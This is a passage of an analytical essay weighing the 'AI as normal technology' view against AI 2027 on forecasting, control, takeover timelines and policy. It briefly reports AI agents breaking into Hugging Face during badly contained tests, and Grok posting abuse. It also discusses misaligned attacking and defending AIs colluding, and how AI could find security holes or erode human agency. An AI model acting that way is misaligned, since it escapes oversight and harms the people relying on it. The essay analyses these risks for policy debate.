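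A commenter on the AI Futures Project reply thought its examples proved less than intended. If each generation of runners beats the last by a smaller margin, the records keep falling but are still approaching a limit.

Narayanan and Kapoor answered that Alexander had missed their premise. They don't think biology sets the limits of human ability, because people owe most of what they can do to their tools. Better polls and better training improve forecasts, and AI may help with both, but people can use these as well as machines can. They argued that a well-trained team with fairly simple software can get nearly everything out of the available information, so sheer calculation doesn't give a computer the decisive advantage in forecasting that it has in chess.

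This answer makes sense of the hypothesis, but the choice of tools then determines whether the hypothesis can be refuted. If the human team may consult the best AI and copy its answer, the team can never do much worse than the AI, so no result would count against the hypothesis. The original wording avoids this problem by allowing the team only "simple automated tools".

The prediction about persuasion is hard to test because it covers only persuading people to act against their own interests, and researchers can't ethically talk volunteers into real harm. They could check whether an AI raises more money for charity than a professional fundraiser does, but donors may not think that giving is against their interests. Persuading someone to give up $20 is also very different from persuading a security guard to open a door.

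Forecasting is easier to test, because tournaments such as those on Metaculus can score people and AI systems on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. A fair test would compare the AI with trained teams using simple software, as the hypothesis specifies, rather than with a single forecaster, and would include enough questions for luck to even out. A narrow win for the AI would be only weak evidence against the hypothesis, since Narayanan and Kapoor predicted only that AI would not do *meaningfully* better.

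Much of this dispute disappears at the level of strong AGI. Strong AGI only has to match top humans, so it could exist even if nothing can forecast elections better than a good human team. The hypotheses conflict with AI 2027 at higher capability levels, where AI 2027 describes AI that is vastly better than anyone at everything.

But Alexander's worry doesn't depend on superintelligence. Even if it is impossible, he writes, people will face machines that are as capable as the most brilliant humans, run many times faster, and can be copied at will by a company. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that a million brilliant copies have only as much power as people give them, because they can't do anything without access to bank accounts, laboratories and networks. Whether people can keep refusing that access is a question about control.

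### Control without alignment

The two sides agree more about alignment than about any other premise. In their joint essay, they say that nobody has solved alignment, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that today's AI should not have autonomous control over data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decisions. They also want control methods that would work even if alignment failed. But the AI 2027 authors expect such methods to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so they consider alignment essential for strong AGI, while Narayanan and Kapoor consider it helpful.

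Narayanan and Kapoor's case relies on ordinary computer security. To fight fraud, email companies scan incoming mail rather than try to make deceptive messages impossible to write. Browsers block suspicious sites, and employers train their staff. Another standard principle is to give each program only the access it needs. Narayanan and Kapoor note that depending on a model's judgment can break this principle, because judging a user's intentions may require access to a lot of the user's private information.

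Alexander thinks these methods work against ordinary criminals but not against an opponent with the resources of a state. He points out that intelligence agencies have excellent computer security but still have to make sure their own officers aren't working for the enemy, which corresponds to alignment. He also warns against relying on AI to defend people from AI, because if the attacking and defending systems are both misaligned, they may make a deal, as the American and Chinese systems do in AI 2027.

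Even good controls only work if people use them, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to try a system on unimportant work before trusting it with anything consequential. These trials would expose a system that misread its instructions. Alexander thinks the most reckless organisations, not the average ones, will determine how fast AI is adopted for important work. In response, he cites Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours after an update in 2025. The company briefly took it down, then restored it, and millions of people went on asking it for facts.

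At today's capability level, the two sides mostly agree that control can work but disagree about how carefully people will apply it. The 2026 break-ins happened in badly contained tests, so they support Alexander's worry about carelessness more than his claim that control must eventually fail.

At the level of strong AGI, the forecasts do disagree. A system that matches the best security experts might find security holes they have missed, and it could search much faster. Other AI systems could look for the holes first, but people would need some reason to trust those systems. Narayanan and Kapoor could suggest using weaker, better-understood AI to guard the stronger system. This might work if the capability gap between the two systems stayed small. If the gap kept growing, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to either slow down the stronger system or rely on alignment after all.

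### Strong AGI in a laboratory in 2030

Three imagined futures show which disagreements remain once the date and capability level are given. In the earlier formula, each future fixes the chance that AI reaches a certain level and leaves open only the chance of a takeover if it does.

In the first case, a company finishes training strong AGI in 2030 and starts selling it. Narayanan and Kapoor have said they would then conclude that their view had failed or was no longer useful. The argument about laboratories would be settled in favor of AI 2027. Neither side would expect the economy to change at the pace of electrification.

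The argument about takeover would continue, because Narayanan and Kapoor also have a case for safety that doesn't depend on slow adoption. They could say that the company should restrict the system's access, monitor it and give it no authority over anything critical. AI 2027 would support these measures but doubt that they would be enough. It doesn't treat disaster as certain at this point either, since in one of its endings people notice the danger and change course.

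If the company told nobody and used the system only for its own research, the two sides would be closer still. They agree in the joint essay that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic, although only the AI 2027 authors expect it to happen.

### Strong AGI reached gradually by 2060

In the second future, AI improves steadily for more than thirty years. Each version spreads through the economy before the next one arrives, and by 2060 AI can do almost everything people can, faster and more cheaply. Both sides would have been wrong about the date, but the way AI developed would look much more like what Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

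One objection is that slow change can still be unprecedented. Electricity took decades to spread, but it left many tasks that only people could do. In this future, almost no such tasks would remain in 2060, however long the change took. Noahpinion similarly notes that nobody counts AI's leap in mathematics since 2023 as an intelligence explosion.

A slower transition helps with many of the usual problems of new technology. Schools can change what they teach, older workers can retire before their jobs disappear, and legislators can correct their first mistakes. But these adjustments mostly help people move from one kind of work to another. Translators would have more time to retrain, but a slower transition wouldn't create other jobs for them.

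In the joint essay, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people would still control AI systems and decide how to use them. By 2060 strong AGI could do that better too, so people would keep these jobs only by choice, through laws, habits or a refusal to hand them over. That isn't absurd, since voters and judges already hold their positions without having to outperform every possible replacement. But no society has ever had to reserve nearly all of its important decisions for people who were worse at making them, while competitors might gain by not doing so. People who fear gradual disempowerment worry about this pressure, and thirty years would give it more time to take effect.

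The objection therefore succeeds if "normal" describes how different the world will be, because strong AGI would not be normal in that sense even if it arrived gradually. But Narayanan and Kapoor say they mean that effects come through deployment, one step at a time, and that people can intervene at each step. In that sense, the word could remain accurate up to 2060. People could still miss every chance to intervene, so in the second future the two sides disagree about whether people would use those chances, however fast AI advances.

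### Thirty years at today's level

In the third future, AI stops improving tomorrow and stays at that level until the late 2050s. That level is below strong AGI, so according to the joint essay AI remains a normal technology. The AI 2027 authors' forecast of superintelligence by 2035 turns out to be wrong, but their claims about what strong AGI would do remain untested. They would have no reason to expect today's systems to take over, because they accept that control can work for weaker AI. Careless people could still do a lot of damage with these systems.

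The remaining dispute is about diffusion, and a future in which AI stopped improving would test it unusually well. At present it is hard to tell whether a law firm uses AI sparingly because lawyers are slow to change or because the AI isn't good enough. In that future, any further spread would have to come from people learning to use the technology and organisations restructuring around it.

Current figures support either expectation. Alexander cites a 2024 study in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in one year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years, and on average the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Both sets of findings can be true if people start using AI long before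 it changes what their firm produces. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect that lag to last for decades. They would be wrong about that if AI reorganised most industries by 2035 without any improvement in its capabilities.

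## Whether a distant danger should be prepared for now

Two people could agree that AI has a 10% chance of taking over in the 2070s, and almost no chance before then, and still disagree about what governments should do today. One might expect plenty of warning in the 2050s and think that laws written now would address the wrong problems. The other might think that the necessary preparation will take forty years, so it should start now.

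People with opposite forecasts can also recommend the same policies. A critic on the forum LessWrong, in *AI is not normal technology*, rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast but thinks their policy conclusions may be correct. The critic thinks AI is abnormal, and that this makes it too dangerous for Western countries to slow down their defences.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Alexander about both dates and policy. But in part of his reply, Alexander assumes that their dates are right and asks what should follow.

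### Why Narayanan and Kapoor would wait

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument starts from their view that nobody can usefully foresee what follows advanced AI, and that people who live with advanced AI will be better placed to prepare for what comes next. In his Jotwell review, the legal scholar Paul Ohm quotes the passage where they say this but changes the timing, so that people would prepare once AI reaches superintelligence, which would leave them no time. Narayanan and Kapoor put the preparation one stage earlier, when advanced AI arrives.

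Narayanan and Kapoor next argue that drastic measures do harm if AI is normal. They mainly mean "nonproliferation", or limiting who can have powerful AI. Governments could do this by licensing developers, restricting chip exports or banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They argue that such limits would leave a few companies in control of the market. If thousands of products relied on the same model, a single flaw could expose all of them, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only those companies' own researchers would have the access that some safety research needs. The whole defence could also fail if somebody leaked a model.

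Narayanan and Kapoor don't think compromise can remove the conflict between two kinds of protection. Protecting people from a superintelligence may require concentrating power over AI, while protecting them from companies and governments that misuse AI requires spreading that power. They add that a liberal state shouldn't restrict freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Alexander replies that laws against AI bias also rest on contested beliefs, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't reject those laws.

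They recommend resilience, the capacity of a society to absorb harm and recover, and describe four groups of measures to build it. Three should help whatever AI becomes: protecting institutions such as the free press, building technical expertise in government, and setting up specific defences such as early warning systems and incident reporting. The fourth includes open models, more competition and several regulators instead of one. They admit that this group could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they would pursue it cautiously and improve their "readiness to change course".

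So they don't propose to ignore the distant danger. They object to measures that are costly if the danger never comes.

### Speculative risks and the pandemic

Narayanan and Kapoor also give takeover less weight because they regard catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and research could show whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Its course was already fixed, and further measurements settled whether it would hit. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast the asteroid with nuclear war, which depends on decisions nobody has made yet, so observation is unlikely to settle in advance whether it will happen.

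In his reply for the AI Futures Project, Alexander calls the distinction between the two kinds of risk incoherent. Someone who knew the whole future would put either risk at 0% or 100%, and everyone else has to rely on judgment. On Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 ranged from 16% to 40%. He adds that Narayanan and Kapoor take the erosion of social trust seriously, though nobody has a precise model of that either.

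Forecasts of AI catastrophe vary more, as the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 collaboration showed. Alexander accepts that the AI case is harder, but he thinks the difference is one of degree.

The distinction is still useful, though more for deciding when to act than for deciding how much to worry. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that advanced AI can't become dangerously misaligned and a 50% chance that it can, in which case the risk of catastrophe is 20%. The overall risk is 10%, the same as for a nuclear war that an analyst rates at 10%. Someone who had to decide today would have equal reason to worry about both. But research could move the AI figure to 0% or 20%, so it may be worth waiting for the research if it will arrive in time. The astronomers could wait because they needed at most a few months of measurements and the possible impact was seven years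 away. With AI, the decisive evidence might come only from the dangerous system itself.

Alexander also thinks that setting speculative risks aside tends to end in disaster, and his main example is COVID-19. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought about the virus. The "growthers" extrapolated from its spread in Wuhan and expected a global pandemic. The "base-raters" pointed out that the world usually doesn't change very quickly and that trends rarely stay stable for long. Alexander recalls people saying that there was "no evidence" of a coming pandemic because predicting one still required assumptions. He thinks they should have acted on their best guess, which was that the conditions for a pandemic were all present.

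Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that pandemics had happened before and AI takeovers haven't. Alexander says that people in early 2020 drew little comfort or guidance from past pandemics. He also anticipates the objection that he picked a scare that came true rather than one that didn't, such as the 1910 panic about Halley's Comet. He says he is claiming only that great uncertainty doesn't justify acting as if safety were certain.

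COVID-19 supports that claim, but it is a poor guide to how much preparation is justified. In February 2020, a government could have bought masks and lost little money if the virus had faded away. Closing every school would have been much harder to justify on the same evidence. Many of the measures Narayanan and Kapoor accept are like buying masks, while the ones they reject are more like closing schools.

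### Debt, antibiotics and other late starts

Alexander then supposes that the danger is 25, 50, 100 or even 200 years away. He says people often wish earlier generations had started sooner, and he gives four examples. A full return to nuclear power could now take decades. The American federal debt has reached $36 trillion. Some bacteria resist almost every antibiotic because doctors prescribed the drugs too freely. Homes in big cities are unaffordable because nobody built enough of them.

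He concedes that distant risks are harder to foresee and that early efforts are less likely to succeed. But he thinks some basic precautions are worthwhile, and that leaving the whole problem to our children would be a betrayal.

One weakness of the examples is that the remedy was already known. A doctor in 1980 who worried about resistant bacteria knew to prescribe fewer antibiotics, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody in 1780 could have written useful safety rules for electricity. Alexander needs to show that some work on AI is useful before anyone knows what the dangerous systems will look like. Alignment research might qualify if its results carry over to later systems, and so might training officials to understand the technology, but a detailed licensing code for the AI systems of 2070 probably wouldn't.

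### Warning time and lead time

Waiting for a warning before preparing is safe only if people act on the warning and it comes early enough for them to finish preparing by the time the danger arrives.

Whether people are ready for a danger depends on whether the warning comes early enough for them to prepare, whatever year the danger arrives. They could be ready for a danger in 2040 with enough warning, and unprepared for one in 2120 if the warning came too late.

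Suppose that AI becomes able to take over in 2076, and that preparing takes 20 years because it requires new research, a treaty and trained inspectors.

| Warning time | Warning arrives | People who waited are ready | Compared with the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 2046 | 2066 | 10 years early |
| 20 years | 2056 | 2076 | Just in time |
| 10 years | 2066 | 2086 | 10 years late |
| 1 year | 2075 | 2095 | 19 years late |

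Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to wait is better if the warning comes 30 years ahead, because people avoid decades of burdensome restrictions and prepare for a danger they understand. If it comes only 10 years ahead, people needed to start before the warning, as Alexander advises. The better choice changes at 20 years' warning. If everyone knew that the danger would come in 2076, they could start in 2056. Since nobody knows the date, anyone who waits is relying on getting at least 20 years' warning.

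Narayanan and Kapoor expect a long warning because they expect gradual change. At the pace AI 2027 describes, people could put off only the preparations that take less than about six months.

However, a slow loss of control might take fifty years and still give no warning that anyone acts on. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview published by the American policy research institute RAND, Benjamin Boudreaux says there may be no clear moment at which people lose the power to decide for themselves. Handing decisions to AI could feel like a relief, until AI has shaped all the options people choose from. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026), Moon and Boudreaux recommend tracking how many people still belong to the groups whose decisions count. They also suggest that organisations check whether they could restore human decision-making,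 which requires keeping people who know how to do the work.

Slow institutions affect both quantities. If hospitals and ministries take decades to adopt AI, some dangers will take longer to develop. But legislatures and regulators are slow too, which makes *P* larger, so Narayanan and Kapoor can't count slow institutions only as protection.

Early work might also be useless, as Ohm's summary of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument suggests. Suppose that the danger has a 10% chance of being real, that the warning has a 40% chance of coming too late, and that, if both are true, work begun now has a 25% chance of preventing the catastrophe. Starting now would then have a 1% chance (0.10 × 0.40 × 0.25) of preventing a catastrophe. That would easily justify a research programme, but whether it would justify licensing every AI developer depends on how bad the catastrophe would be and how much the licences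 would cost. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such calculations, partly because some people treat extinction as almost infinitely bad, which can outweigh everything else. Even without the numbers, they need to argue that warning will come early, that early work won't help, or that it costs too much.

### What both sides would do now

In the Asterisk essay, both sides endorse a list of policies for any future they consider possible:

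- Governments should require the developers of the most advanced AI to disclose their safety measures. Independent auditors should evaluate systems during training as well as at the end, and the law should protect whistleblowers and outside safety researchers.
- Governments should hire people who can evaluate AI models and follow how the technology is spreading.
- Nobody should let current AI systems control critical systems on their own.
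- Governments should watch for rapid progress that a company keeps secret. News of capabilities, safety incidents and control methods should reach the public quickly.

The two sides don't need to agree on a date to support these policies. Transparency makes *W* longer because outsiders learn about a dangerous capability sooner. Skilled officials make *P* shorter because the government doesn't have to start by finding people who understand the problem.

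The agreement on critical systems covers only current AI. In a footnote, the AI 2027 side says it may make sense to hand important decisions to AI in the future, once there is rigorous evidence that the systems are aligned or adequately controlled. In the normal-technology view, people keep making those decisions.

Both sides also support research on AI risks, but they disagree about which research is underfunded. Narayanan and Kapoor say that safety research concentrates on harmful capabilities and neglects questions such as how criminals actually use AI. They propose more funding for those questions as a healthy compromise. Alexander replies that papers on bias, privacy and similar problems already outnumber papers on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at major conferences. He roughly estimates that more than 400 people at Microsoft alone work on the first kind of problem,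 while about 125 people across all companies work on the second. Narayanan and Kapoor were criticizing what they call AI safety research, so part of this dispute is about what the term includes.

Alexander describes the other side as perhaps 75% allies, but agreement between the two camps hasn't produced much law. Narayanan and Kapoor write in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) that the United States had taken no concrete federal action even on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety research. Narayanan's earlier slides for the World Bank conference were more optimistic, and gave the pair's answer on readiness for catastrophic risks as "we have work to do but we're on track".

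### Who may have powerful AI

The main policy dispute is over restrictions on powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's May 2026 essay replies to Thompson, who accepts their view of AI's effect on jobs but thinks its dangers may justify extraordinary regulation. In their view, a measure is more extraordinary the more it acts on harms that haven't happened, burdens people who aren't directly responsible, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They consider testing models before release a modest measure by this standard, and think it could give defenders time to prepare. They also consider export controls on chips modest. They object most to giving the government the power to decide which models anyone may release.

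They argue that such a system would gain little time. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the main techniques for building AI are widely known. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions would have to get stricter to keep working. They prefer to protect the likely targets, for instance by using AI to find security holes in hospitals and power grids, and by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Programs that find software flaws faster than any person have been freely available for years, and defenders have made them part of routine security work.

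But this is mostly an argument about misuse. Alexander says he doesn't want to ban open models while leaving companies alone, and that he expects companies' own systems to become dangerous long before open ones do. He is more interested in rules for those companies and in treaties, such as an agreement between the United States and China to slow down. If the first dangerous system is one a company hasn't released, it doesn't matter how quickly others could copy it. Narayanan and Kapoor's worries about government power would still apply to the rules Alexander wants, and cheaper training would make a treaty harder to enforce.

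The two sides also disagree about which policies would be easier to reverse. Alexander argues that spreading AI widely makes it harder to respond to a surprise, just as a government could tighten sanctions on terrorists more quickly in a world with a few large banks than in one with thousands of cryptocurrencies. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that emergency powers over AI would become permanent and then extend to the next technology. The historical examples they cite are mixed, since the American government eventually dropped its restrictions on encryption software, while the surveillance that followed terrorist attacks with dynamite kept growing. Open release is harder to reverse than a law that a legislature can repeal, because no one can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. That is a good reason to treat open release of the most capable models as the riskiest part of the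 resilience programme.

### Keeping options open

In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) at RAND look for a goal that could bring such camps together. They argue that to benefit from AI, people need a way of living with it in which humans keep meaningful agency, and enough stability between rival powers to develop that way of living. Yuan (2026), introducing a Chinese translation of the paper, emphasises that the United States and China share an interest in keeping the power to determine their own futures.

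Both sides of the normal-technology debate could accept this goal, but it doesn't settle whether to restrict AI. Someone who fears a superintelligence would say that a treaty preserves humanity's options, while Narayanan and Kapoor would say that concentrating AI in a few companies limits them.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also at RAND, make that choice in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They propose that the United States build resilience and preserve its long-term options whatever course AGI takes, without restricting the pace of progress. The strategy is close to the policy Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, but it does not depend on their forecast. It also covers hostile military AI, which they leave out.

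The stability that Predd and colleagues want may take a long time to build. An essay listed in RAND's *Research and Commentary* argues that nuclear strategists had time to adapt to their new weapons, but that there won't be such time with AGI. Rival countries may therefore have to build parts of a security system in advance. Here *P* includes years of negotiation, so waiting for a clear warning would be riskier than it is for a rule that one government can pass alone.

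### After the break-ins

It isn't clear whether the events of summer and autumn 2026 changed either side's recommendations. Narayanan and Kapoor published their defence of resilience two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In early September, *At a glance*, a list of their most important essays, included no later essay on government policy. The AI 2027 team's *AI 2040: Plan A* recommends a verified deal between the United States and China, but Alexander had already favoured treaties of that kind in 2025.

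Narayanan and Kapoor promise to change course if AI's trajectory changes, but they don't specify what would count as a change. They admit that they underestimated AI's progress in cybersecurity, which suggests that there may be less warning in that field than they assumed. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic might also count as a change, but people who expect gradual progress could see it as one more step in that progress.

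Narayanan and Kapoor would be easier to hold to their promise if they named a threshold in advance. They could say, for example, that they would support stricter limits once AI agents regularly write research papers that the original researchers accept. The threshold would also have to come early enough to leave time to prepare. This one might leave decades if they are right about the pace of change, but it would leave a few months in AI 2027.
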